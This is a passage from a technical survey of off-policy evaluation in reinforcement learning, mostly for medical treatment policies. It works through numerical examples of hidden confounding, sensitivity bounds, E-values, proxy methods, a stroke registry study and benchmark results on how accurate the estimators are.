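The last two rows matter most in practice. A perfect annotation predicts the patient's outcome if the new policy makes all later decisions. A clinician can hardly imagine that outcome and would have to predict it again for each policy. Predicting the outcome under usual care is more realistic, but the simulator supplied all the annotations, so the experiment does not show how accurate real clinicians' guesses are. For an unrecorded action, any average error in those guesses directly biases the estimate. If clinicians overrate the treatment of mild patients by 10 points, the estimated value of treating everyone is 5 points too high.

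Annotating every untaken action can also be an impractical amount of work. The sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used cover 19,275 patients, with about 13 steps per patient and 24 alternatives at each step, so annotating them all would take about six million judgements. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) study which annotations to buy on a limited budget. They use annotations only in the outcome model of a doubly robust estimator for single decisions, so wrong annotations increase the variance but cause no bias if the behaviour probabilities are known and coverage holds.

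Looking at one state and action on its own, a first annotation does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le (1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the annotator's bias, $n$ the number of recorded outcomes, $\sigma^2$ their variance, and $\Delta$ the extra variance of the annotations. More annotations are not always better. Suppose a treatment has four recorded patients, a 60% survival rate and a 10% chance of being the clinicians' choice, and an annotator is 20 points too optimistic but no noisier than real outcomes. About eight annotations are best, and beyond that the shared bias begins to outweigh the gain from averaging. With a very noisy annotator the pattern can reverse, so that a few annotations hurt and a large batch helps.

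Choosing annotations this way reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a synthetic clinical problem, compared with using none. The reduction was 10.77% in a problem built from 6.1 million records of students' work, with three language models as annotators. When Xiang and colleagues had to estimate the annotators' biases from a small pilot, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. These gains are modest, since the last two figures amount to cutting the typical error by about 10% and 4%, and they apply to actions that the records already cover. If nobody has ever taken an action, the doubly robust correction has no residuals to use, and the estimate again depends on the annotators being right.

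## Unobserved confounding

An analyst can find a gap in coverage by counting who got which treatment. Counting does not reveal a hidden reason for the clinicians' choices. Suppose the hospital in the original worked example had never recorded severity. Its file would contain only this:

| Clinicians' decision | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 500 | 335 | 67% |
| Do not treat | 500 | 400 | 80% |

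Coverage looks ideal, with half the patients in each row. But without data on severity, all the estimators reduce to the raw averages, as they did when they valued treating everyone at 67%. They value treating no one at 80%, compared with 73.5% for the clinicians' policy. The true value of treating no one is 65%, so switching to it from the clinicians' policy would cause 85 more deaths per 1,000 patients, although the estimates predict 65 fewer.

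More data only narrows the 95% confidence interval around the wrong number, from 76.5–83.5% with 1,000 patients to 79.6–80.4% with 100,000. Requiring the lower bound of the estimated gain over the clinicians to be above zero fails too, because the estimated gain is 6.5 points and its lower bound is 3.8 points even with 1,000 patients.

The error arises because severity influenced both treatment and survival. If the clinicians had tossed a fair coin for each patient, deleting severity would have caused no error. Logging each patient's actual probability of treatment would also have prevented it. The 360 untreated mild survivors would get a weight of 1.25 and the 40 untreated severe survivors a weight of 5, which gives the correct total of 650 survivors per 1,000. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) cites a result by Chandak and colleagues that extends this correction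 to sequences with very general hidden confounding. Software can log the probabilities it requires, but clinicians can't because they don't know their own probabilities of choosing each treatment.

### Negative controls

Nobody can prove from the records that hidden confounding is absent, but an analyst can sometimes show that it is present. One way is to check a negative control outcome, which is something the treatment can't affect. Suppose the hospital takes a blood sample from every patient on arrival, and the result comes back after the treatment decision. The test is positive for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so half of all patients test positive under any treatment policy.

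Only 32% of untreated patients, however, tested positive. An analyst who evaluates "treat no one" with the test result as the outcome would conclude that the policy lowers the share of positive tests from 50% to 32%. A treatment decision can't change blood drawn before it, so the untreated patients must already have differed from the treated ones.

A negative control action is one that can't affect the outcome, such as a prescription for reading glasses. If it seems to save lives, something else about the patients who got it must be responsible. Passing this check is weaker evidence against confounding than failing it is for confounding, because the control may be unrelated to the unobserved confounder. A check that used blood group instead, for example, would probably have found no difference even if confounding were present.

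### Bounding the effect of a hidden factor

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the marginal sensitivity model, a hidden factor $u$ can multiply or divide the odds of the recorded action by at most $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

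The analyst can estimate $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ from the records but not $\pi_b(a \mid s,u)$. Rearranging gives a range for the unknown weight:

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}-1\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)} \;\le\; 1+\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}-1\right)$$

In the file without severity, the estimated probability of no treatment is one half. With $\Gamma = 4$, the true probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the weight anywhere from 1.25 to 5. The worst case for treating no one gives the 400 survivors the smallest weight and the 100 deaths the largest:

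$$\frac{400 \times 1.25}{400 \times 1.25 + 100 \times 5} = 50\%$$

Swapping the weights gives the best case, 94%.

| $\Gamma$ | Range for treating no one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.44 | 73.5% to 85% |
| 2 | 67% to 89% |
| 4 | 50% to 94% |

The claim that treating no one beats the clinicians fails at about $\Gamma = 1.44$. A hidden factor could overturn it by giving patients who would survive untreated a 59% chance of going untreated, and those who would die a 41% chance. Severity has a much stronger effect, changing the odds by a factor of 4, and the range for $\Gamma = 4$ includes the true 65%.

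These bounds are slightly too wide, because true inverse probabilities must also average 1 over the whole file. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) imposes a constraint of this kind. Adding the constraint here lowers the upper bound at $\Gamma = 4$ to 87.5% and raises the breaking point from 1.44 to 1.65.

An analyst can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the records. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions about it, and reporting the value at which the conclusion fails. An analyst can also check how much the recorded factors change the odds of a decision. If age alone changes them by a factor of 2, a conclusion that fails at $\Gamma = 1.44$ is hard to defend.

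Values of $\Gamma$ from different papers may not be comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with the same record but different hidden factors, instead of comparing one patient with the average. In their model, severity has a $\Gamma$ of 16, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones.

### Why bounds widen with the horizon

Each decision multiplies the weight by another uncertain factor. Suppose the estimated probability of the recorded action is 50% at every decision and $\Gamma$ is only 1.1, so the true probability could be between about 48% and 52%. The largest possible weight is then $1.1$ times the smallest after one decision and $1.1^H$ times the smallest after $H$ decisions.

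| Decisions | Range around an estimate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% to 81% |
| 5 | 71% to 87% |
| 10 | 61% to 91% |
| 20 | 37% to 96% |

These ranges ignore the constraint on the average weight, so the tightest possible ones may be narrower. But the bias can grow very fast with the number of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a hidden fair coin that alone determines the outcome. In medical terms, half the patients are robust and survive, half are frail and die, and treatment changes nothing, so always treating and never treating both have a true value of 50%. If clinicians treat robust patients 59% of the time and frail ones 41% of the time at each decision, $\Gamma$ is 2 in their model. Even with unlimited data, the estimated value of always treating is then 59% after one decision, 85% after five and 97% after ten, by which point nearly all the patients treated every time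 are robust. The estimate for never treating is 3% after ten decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable if hidden factors can affect every decision. They therefore study cases where only one known decision is confounded, such as when to give the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis. A hidden factor such as undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis and hence the antibiotics, while later treatment may follow protocols based on recorded measurements.

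A crude lower bound for this case divides every positive reward by $\Gamma$ and multiplies every negative one by $\Gamma$. Their tighter bound keeps the known outcomes of patients who took the action and estimates only the others' outcomes. It does this with a regression that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. In the file without severity, the regression predicts a rate of $4/(4+\Gamma)$ for treated patients had they gone untreated. At $\Gamma = 16$ that is 20%, and averaging it with the 80% observed for untreated patients gives a lower bound of 50%. On this scale, the claim for treating no one fails at $\Gamma = 1.97$ with the tighter bound and at 1.09 with the crude one.

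A sepsis simulation with up to five decisions compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. The true confounding level was $\Gamma = 5$. The tighter bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the crude bounds stopped being informative at 1.75, well below the true level.

They also simulated speech therapy for minimally verbal children with autism, with two decisions and confounding only in the second. In one version, a policy that adds a speech device for slow responders was truly worse than using the device from the start. Standard evaluation ranked it higher even when the true $\Gamma$ was 2, and the bounds correctly showed that this ranking was not robust. In another version, the adaptive policy was truly better, and the bounds confirmed this up to $\Gamma = 4.2$.

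These results assume that only one decision is confounded and that we know which one. If even a handful of decisions may be confounded, the method can't solve the resulting optimisation problem. The assumption is also doubtful for a treatment like vasopressors, which clinicians adjust many times while watching the patient.

Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors at every decision but assume that the ratio of the time the two policies spend in a recorded state is the same for every value of the hidden factor. This holds, for example, if the factor is drawn afresh at each step, regardless of earlier actions. They also apply the assumption to fixed traits such as socio-economic status. Their method searches for the highest and lowest policy values that satisfy both the sensitivity model and the balance condition for state ratios. Because it weights states instead of trajectories, it avoids multiplying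 probability ratios across all the steps.

Kallus and Zhou tested their bounds on a two-state problem and a grid of nine squares. In the two-state test, the hidden factor moved the probability of an action between 25% and 75%, and the bounds contained the true value at $\Gamma = 3$, the true strength of the confounding. The bounds don't cover hidden factors that respond to earlier treatment, such as how ill a patient looks to the nurse. Kallus and Zhou warn that if such factors can have arbitrary effects, the bounds may need to be "exponentially conservative".

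### E-values

Medical papers often report a single number, the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio, $RR$, which is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole association. For $RR > 1$,

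$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The formula comes from a limit on the bias. A factor whose risk ratios with treatment and outcome are $x$ and $y$ can inflate the observed ratio by at most $xy/(x+y-1)$. Setting $x = y = E$ and solving for $E$ gives the formula.

In the file without severity, 33% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients died, which gives a risk ratio of 1.65 and an E-value of 2.7. Severity's associations with treatment and death both exceed 2.7, because severe disease is four times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by 6 without treatment and by 8 with it.

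But an E-value alone can't show whether such a factor exists. It also depends on how the analyst frames the outcome. In the same file, comparing survival instead of death gives a risk ratio of 1.19 and an E-value of only 1.7. Calculating an E-value assumes that the rest of the analysis is correct, including the models and the adjustment for recorded factors. The difference between two policies' values is also not a risk ratio, so an analyst has to convert it, and the stroke study below shows how badly the conversion can go wrong.

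### Recovering the value from proxies

Proximal methods are designed to remove the bias, not just bound its size, using two imperfect indicators of the hidden factor. Suppose the hospital has the blood test described above and symptom scores from an earlier visit, which were high for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the blood test as if it measured severity perfectly gives an estimate of 76% for treating no one. That is better than the earlier estimate of 80%, but it is still 11 points too high and above the clinicians' 73.5%.

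The proximal approach instead looks for a bridge function $h(W,a)$ of the test result $W$ and the action $a$, whose average among patients with the same hidden severity $U$ equals their average outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,a) \mid U, a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid U, a\big]$$

The logged data do not include $U$, but if $h$ satisfies this equation, it must also give the right average within each group defined by the symptom score $Z$, and those averages can be computed from the data.

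| Earlier symptom score | Untreated patients | Survivors | Negative blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 340 | 296 | 260 |
| High | 160 | 104 | 80 |

Let $h$ be $x$ for a negative test and $y$ for a positive one. The two rows give $260x + 80y = 296$ and $80x + 80y = 104$, so $x \approx 1.07$ and $y \approx 0.23$. The value of $x$ can exceed 1 because $x$ and $y$ are not survival rates. Half of all patients test negative and half test positive, so the estimated value of treating no one is $(1.07 + 0.23)/2 = 65\%$, which matches the true value.

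This works only under conditions that the records can't fully confirm. Among patients of the same severity, the blood test must be unrelated to the treatment decision, which would not hold if clinicians saw the result before deciding. The symptom score must also be unrelated to survival and to the test, except through severity. Together, the proxies must reflect every hidden factor that mattered. If clinicians also responded to frailty, which neither proxy reflects, the equations would still have a solution, but it would generally be wrong.

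Weak proxies magnify sampling error. If the test were positive for 55% of severe patients and 45% of mild ones, $x$ would be 3.15 and $y$ would be −1.85, and small sampling errors in the table would become large errors in the estimate.

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) extended the idea to sequences of decisions. It uses the observations at successive steps as proxies for the hidden state, so no special test is necessary. The observations must have at least as many possible values as the hidden state, and the matrix that relates one observation to the next must be invertible for every action. With two possible values, this means the previous observation must help predict the current one. This condition fails if the hidden state is independent from step to step.

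They also constructed an example in which ordinary importance sampling ranks two policies in the wrong order. With one choice of rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is about 0.59 for the behaviour policy and about 0.12 for the target policy, but importance sampling estimates the target policy's value as 0.62.

In a synthetic medical task, the hidden factors were the doctor's mood and impression of the patient. In a typical version, importance sampling became more biased as the confounding grew and eventually ranked the worse policy higher, while the proxy estimate stayed accurate. In another version, found by a deliberate search, the matrices that the proxy estimate has to invert were nearly non-invertible, and the estimate became noisy. Each test used ten million trajectories of four steps, far more than any hospital has.

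Bennett and Kallus add a second bridge function that stands in for the inverse treatment probability, and combine the two in a doubly robust estimator. They also describe several possible proxies. Using the previous and current observations is simplest, but the target policy can then depend only on the current observation. A policy that uses several past observations needs an older proxy, which may be only weakly related to the present. If the logged data include measurements that the target policy will not use, those can serve as a proxy instead.

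*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) made the method practical for continuous measurements by learning the bridge functions with flexible models such as neural networks. In a toy problem with 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps, the true value was 4.94. An estimator that treated the observation as the full state gave 7.0, and the paper's estimator gave 5.01. With the direction of the confounding reversed, the true value was 5.03 and the estimates were 3.01 and 5.07, respectively. The method requires that bridge functions exist, but they need not be unique.

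*Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits and applies the bridge functions on different parts of the data to improve their estimates, but still assumes that the functions exist and that the proxies are informative enough to determine them.

### Instruments and comparisons with trials

Rawat defines an instrumental variable as one that changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. One treats 70% of patients and the other 30%, and survival is 5 points higher among the first doctor's patients. Dividing 5 points by the 40-point difference in treatment rates gives a benefit of 12.5 points per treated patient, even if the data don't record how sick each patient was.

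The calculation requires that both doctors see similar patients and that, apart from how often they treat, the doctors don't differ in any way that affects survival. The second condition may fail because a doctor who treats more patients may also watch them more closely. The result also describes only patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. Evaluating "treat no one" requires extending the result to everyone, which takes a further assumption. Researchers have extended instrumental-variable methods to sequences of decisions, but each decision then needs its own variation in treatment.

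In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) tried using each hospital's anticoagulant prescribing rate as an instrument for treatment among 6,458 patients with an irregular heartbeat in a Korean stroke registry. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics also differed with it, so Rhee rejected the estimate. Even if all 28 had been balanced, unrecorded care could still have differed.

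A randomised trial offers a more direct check, because randomisation makes treatment independent of hidden factors. An analyst can apply the same method to a treatment that a trial has already tested and compare the results. In the worked example, a trial would find survival about 12.5 points higher with treatment, while an analyst using the file without severity would estimate that it is 13 points lower. If the results agreed, that would support the method only for similar patients, treatments and outcomes.

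Rhee's registry analysis found lower mortality with two antiplatelet drugs, which Rhee considered consistent with two large trials, CHANCE and POINT. But those trials, which enrolled patients with minor strokes or brief stroke-like attacks, found fewer recurrent strokes and no reduction in deaths. The registry analysis found no reduction in recurrent ischaemic strokes, those caused by a blocked artery. It also associated anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes, with more recurrences. Rhee attributes this to confounding, since the patients who got anticoagulants had had worse strokes and the comparison group had only 527 people.

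### The stroke registry study

Rhee mainly asked whether a learned policy could choose drugs to prevent further strokes better than physicians do. The registry covers 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis used the 44,894 patients who were admitted after a 2018 guideline change and had a known outcome at three months. The policy chose from six drug combinations at two points, in the acute phase and at discharge. The reward came mostly from the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, divided by six so a one-point improvement counts as 0.167.

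Importance sampling was too unreliable to use because the effective sample size was about 94 patients and the largest weight was nearly $10^{15}$. Rhee therefore used fitted Q evaluation to estimate the learned policy's value minus the physicians'.

| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 4.70 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 18.37 |
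| Three-month outcome, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 3.50 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 | none |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 2.65 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 11.44 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | none |

Despite a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value above 18, the improvement in the second row was no longer distinguishable from zero after Rhee adjusted the rewards for patients' predicted outcomes. The same was true for the one-year outcome, available for 35,744 patients. To make the adjustment, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 characteristics recorded before treatment. The model explained 70% of the variance. Rhee then replaced the outcome in the reward with the difference between the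 actual and predicted outcomes, did the same for early deterioration, and trained and evaluated policies on the new rewards.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". On this account, the three-month outcome mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival, and this wrongly appears in the evaluation as a benefit of the policy. Because the bias enters through the reward, an E-value for unrecorded factors does not detect it.

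The results undermine the claim of improvement, but this explanation is incomplete. The prediction depends only on what was known before treatment, so subtracting it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. In an exact evaluation of a fixed policy, this would not change the comparison with the physicians. The drop must therefore have other causes. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the new rewards also left out the original's extra penalty for death and bonus for a good recovery. Errors in the fitted Q functions probably contributed, since a small treatment effect is harder to isolate by regression when severity dominates the outcome.

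Two rows of the table suggest how large such errors could be. Their rewards differ only by a prediction based on pre-treatment information, which should change neither the best policy nor its advantage over the physicians. Yet the estimates, −0.0065 and +0.0025, differ by 0.0090, almost as much as the headline improvement of 0.0101. Their confidence intervals are only about 0.01 wide and evidently leave out much of the uncertainty from training and evaluation.

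The E-value of 18.37 was also misleading because it reflects statistical precision more than the size of the effect. Rhee calculated the risk ratio behind it by dividing the estimated improvement by its standard error and taking the exponential. Halving the standard error of the same estimate would raise the E-value from 18 to about 178, although a hidden factor could explain the effect just as easily. The improvement was tiny, equivalent to about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale.

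Rhee also compared patients who got statins with those who did not, using separate outcome models for the two groups and no reinforcement learning. Removing prognosis reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients for whom both choices were reasonably common. A pre-treatment prediction should cancel out here too, so this drop also suggests errors in the outcome models.

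All these checks used only recorded characteristics. They showed that the apparent improvement was fragile even without accounting for factors missing from the registry, such as a physician's impression of a patient's frailty.

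## How accurate the estimates are where the truth is known

Rhee could not check the stroke policy's estimated value against its true value, because the policy had never been used to choose anyone's treatment. In a simulator, the true value is easy to measure. Researchers log data under one policy and give the estimators only those records. They then run the target policy, average the rewards it earns, and compare that average with each estimate. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran each target policy 10,000 times to establish its value.

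Most tests report the error of the estimates, their rank correlation with the true values, or the regret, which is the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. Relative mean squared error is the average squared error divided by the square of the true value, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimated order is right, 0 that it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 that it is exactly backwards. Some papers also report regret@5, the value lost if a developer tries the five policies with the highest estimates and keeps the best.

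### Simulated games and robots

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators on eight simulated tasks, from small graphs to Enduro, an Atari driving game with 1,000 steps. They varied the amount of data, the horizon, the randomness of the task and the distance between the two policies. No estimator was consistently best. The table shows how often some of the better estimators came within 10% of the best result, and the conditions for which the researchers recommend them.

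| Estimator | Near the top | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Badly wrong models |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| State weighting | 19.0% | Long horizons, similar policies |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short horizons, similar policies |

Even the most successful estimator was close to the best in only 30% of conditions. Estimators that use weights did relatively worse when transitions were random, because the weights magnified the noise. When the researchers hid part of the state, doubly robust methods did much better than regression alone. On Enduro, no regression method convincingly beat a plain average of the recorded returns, which amounts to assuming that the new policy is worth the same as the old one.

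The distance between the policies affected the error at least as much as the horizon did. A probability ratio of 2 over ten decisions and a ratio of 32 over two decisions both give a maximum weight of 1,024. In a comparison matched this way, Voloshin and colleagues found that a longer horizon made the error about 10 times larger, while a comparable increase in the distance between policies made it about 100 times larger.

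Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built two sets of tasks using simulated robots with continuous movements. In the easier set, the data came from agents at all stages of training, so coverage was good, and the target policies were learned from the same data. In the harder set, the data came from sources as varied as random movement and human operators, and the target policies were trained separately. The average rank correlation was 0.69 on the easier set and 0.25 on the harder one. If values and errors are roughly bell-shaped, these correlations mean putting a random pair of policies in the right order about 75% and about 58% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

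Fitted Q evaluation had the lowest average absolute error on the harder set, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimators ranked the policies better. On some tasks in the easier set, a dynamics model gave every policy about the same value. On others, fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, which is a worse failure for anyone using the estimate to decide whether a policy is safe.

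An average can also hide the tasks where an estimator tends to rank worse policies above better ones. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) compared methods on 12 tasks, and every standard estimator had a negative rank correlation on at least one of them.

The estimates are best for policies that stay close to the data. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), rank correlations were above 0.9 on most tasks for policies from two learning algorithms that encourage imitation of the behaviour policy. For policies from D4PG, which doesn't encourage imitation, the correlations were quite low on the hardest tasks, which involved simulated walking and running.

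### Recommendations in a live shop

Off-policy estimates can be checked against real results when a live system runs two policies side by side. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that did this for seven days in November 2019. For each user impression, the site chose at random between two policies. One picked items at random, and the other, Thompson sampling, favoured items that had attracted clicks. An analyst can use either policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the other policy's actual click rate.

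In the campaign that covered all 80 items, the random policy had a click rate of 0.35% and Thompson sampling had 0.50%. Using the click rate logged under Thompson sampling as the estimate for the random policy would give a figure 43% too high, and a useful method has to do much better than that. The 95% interval for the random policy's click rate extends about 3% of its value in either direction, so the data can't show which of two estimators is more accurate when both have errors smaller than that.

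The random policy's log has about 1.37 million records, but a new policy that always showed a given kind of user the same item would match only one record in 80, or about 17,000. At a click rate of 0.5%, those records would contain about 86 clicks, so chance alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 11% of its value. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) tests estimators on random samples of 30,000 and 300,000 records from the same campaign. In a sample of 30,000 of the random policy's records, the same new policy would match about 375, with about two clicks.

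### Ranking policies for simulated sepsis

The shop makes one decision at a time, whereas Tang and Wiens studied a problem closer to the hospital's, with up to 20 decisions per patient. Their simulator tracks four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes, and a policy chooses among eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Survival scores +1 and death −1. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training times, scored each on 10,000 separate episodes, and repeated the experiment ten times.

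| Score used for ranking | Rank correlation | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 | Close to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Scores spread over almost the whole range |
| Dynamics model | 0.66 | Nearly every policy scored close to 0 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 | Regret sometimes above 0.5 |
| Value function from training | Below 0.3 | High regret |

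The dynamics model was useless for predicting survival but still ranked the policies reasonably well. The doubly robust estimator ranked them worse than either of its two components did. A regret of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to roughly 25 percentage points of survival, so picking the policy with the best doubly robust score could be disastrous.

Importance sampling was noisy partly because the logged treatments were random. With eight equally likely actions, an episode of five decisions has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching a deterministic policy. Tang and Wiens gave each target policy a 1% chance of choosing some other action, so more episodes count toward the estimate, but the policy being evaluated is slightly different.

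With every method, the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one about as good as the best. This helps a developer who can test five policies, but a hospital would need a trial to test them. The result also suggests a procedure that takes less computation, which is to pick the top 24 policies by importance sampling and rank only those with fitted Q evaluation. This worked at least as well as running fitted Q evaluation on all 96, except with very small validation sets of about 500 episodes.

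Random treatment makes evaluation easier because every action appears in the records, but real clinicians act more like a near-optimal policy that explores only occasionally. When Tang and Wiens collected the validation data with such a policy, regret was generally slightly higher.

### Choosing an estimator without the truth

These results show which estimators suit which conditions, but an analyst often can't tell which conditions apply. For example, Voloshin and colleagues' advice depends on whether the outcome model is badly wrong, which they concede is hard to judge. In ordinary machine learning, an analyst could compare estimators by their error on held-out data, but here the held-out data don't contain the target policy's value. The network size and length of training for fitted Q evaluation are hard to choose for the same reason.

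Comparing candidate Q functions by their one-step error, the squared difference between a prediction and the reward plus the next prediction, can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose that under the target policy half the patients improve overnight and all of them survive, while the other half do not improve and all of them die. The true predictions are 50% on day one, then 100% or 0%. A rival candidate predicts 60% on day one, then 80% or 30%. The true candidate is off by 50 points on day one, whatever happens overnight, and by nothing on day two, so its average squared error is 0.125. The rival is off by 20 or 30 points on both days, for an average of 0.065. The rival has the lower error even though it overestimates the policy's value by ten points, because squaring penalises the true candidate for uncertainty that no day-one prediction could remove.

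van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this by averaging before the errors lose their signs. Their method compares the candidates in pairs. For candidates $i$ and $j$, it multiplies each of candidate $i$'s one-step errors by the difference between the two candidates' predictions and averages the products over held-out records:

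$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\hat q_i - \hat q_j\big)(s_t,a_t)\,\Big(\hat q_i(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\, \hat v_i(s_{t+1})\Big)\right|$$

The method then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidates, which limits the influence of very bad ones. Each candidate's score is its worst result against any other candidate, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the two-day example, the true candidate's errors of +50 and −50 points cancel, so its $M$ is zero. The other candidate's $M$ is 0.035, so the method selects the true one.

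The guarantee for this basic version requires a condition on how the logged data relate to the target policy's behaviour, which can fail when the target policy differs from the one that collected the data. A second version removes this condition by weighting the records by an occupancy ratio, but that ratio must also be estimated. Neither version's result can be better than its best candidate.

On 60 test problems with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the basic tournament's choices had an average error of 1.78 in units of return. The average error was 2.46 for the better variant of LSTD-Tournament, a related method from 2025, and 6.75 for choosing by squared one-step error. With poor coverage, the errors rose to 5.26, 6.50 and 12.02, respectively.

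The gains disappeared on a harder test that used Fu and colleagues' target policies. Across 220 combinations of robot, data set and policy, with 60 versions of fitted Q evaluation to choose from each time, both new tournaments and both variants of the 2025 method had average errors of 0.59 to 0.60 of the range between the worst and best policies' values. Guessing the midpoint of that range every time, without looking at the data, could never give an error above 0.5, though a real analyst wouldn't know the range. The errors were probably this large because all 60 candidates were often poor. A few extreme failures don't explain the result, since they would have pushed the root mean squared error far above the 0.69 to 0.71 that van der Laan and colleagues report. Five years after Fu and colleagues published their benchmark, analysts have better ways to choose among estimates, but the estimates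 can still be very inaccurate on these tasks.

Another approach, used by *OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), is to blend the estimators. It resamples the records to estimate the size of each estimator's errors and how correlated they are, then picks the blend with the lowest estimated mean squared error. Suppose a regression has a standard error of 3 points and importance sampling has one of 6, with independent errors. The best blend gives the regression 80% of the weight and has a standard error of about 2.7 points. But resampling mainly measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If the regression is ten points too high in every sample, it still gets 80% of the weight, and the blend is eight points too high.

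### How often confidence intervals contain the truth

If an estimate may be far off, a trustworthy interval would at least show it. The most cautious intervals use concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value without assuming that errors are bell-shaped. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. If every weighted reward lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy's value is no lower than

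$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} - b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the original worked example, the largest weight is 5 and the file has 1,000 patients, so the 95% lower bound for treating everyone is about 58%, which is 19 points below the estimate of 77.5%. A normal approximation for the same estimator gives a lower bound of about 70%. Treating everyone is better than the clinicians' policy, but neither bound would show this because both are below the clinicians' 73.5%.

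Longer horizons make the bound useless. With ten decisions, a largest weight of 1,024 and 10,000 trajectories, the lower bound on survival is below −1,000%. Bringing it within five percentage points of the estimate would take about 630 million trajectories.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's 2015 method reduced this problem by capping large weighted returns. If no reward is negative, capping can only bias the estimate downwards, so a lower bound stays valid. The method also uses an inequality that depends less on the largest possible value. Even so, Wang and colleagues say such bounds are often overly conservative.

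The bootstrap gives narrower intervals by treating the file as a stand-in for the whole population. It repeatedly draws a new file of the same size from the recorded trajectories, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate each time to show how much it varies. It should draw whole trajectories, because drawing single steps ignores the dependence between steps in the same patient's stay. Wang and colleagues' model-based bootstrap, from September 2026, instead generates artificial trajectories from a fitted model.

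They tested both kinds on cliff walking, a grid game in which the player loses 1 point for each step and 50 for falling off the cliff. The target policy was nearly optimal, and the behaviour policy mostly exploited what it had learned but sometimes explored. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value over 100 repetitions, and their average width.

| Trajectories | Whole-trajectory bootstrap | Model-based bootstrap |
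|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 72%, width 687 |
| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |
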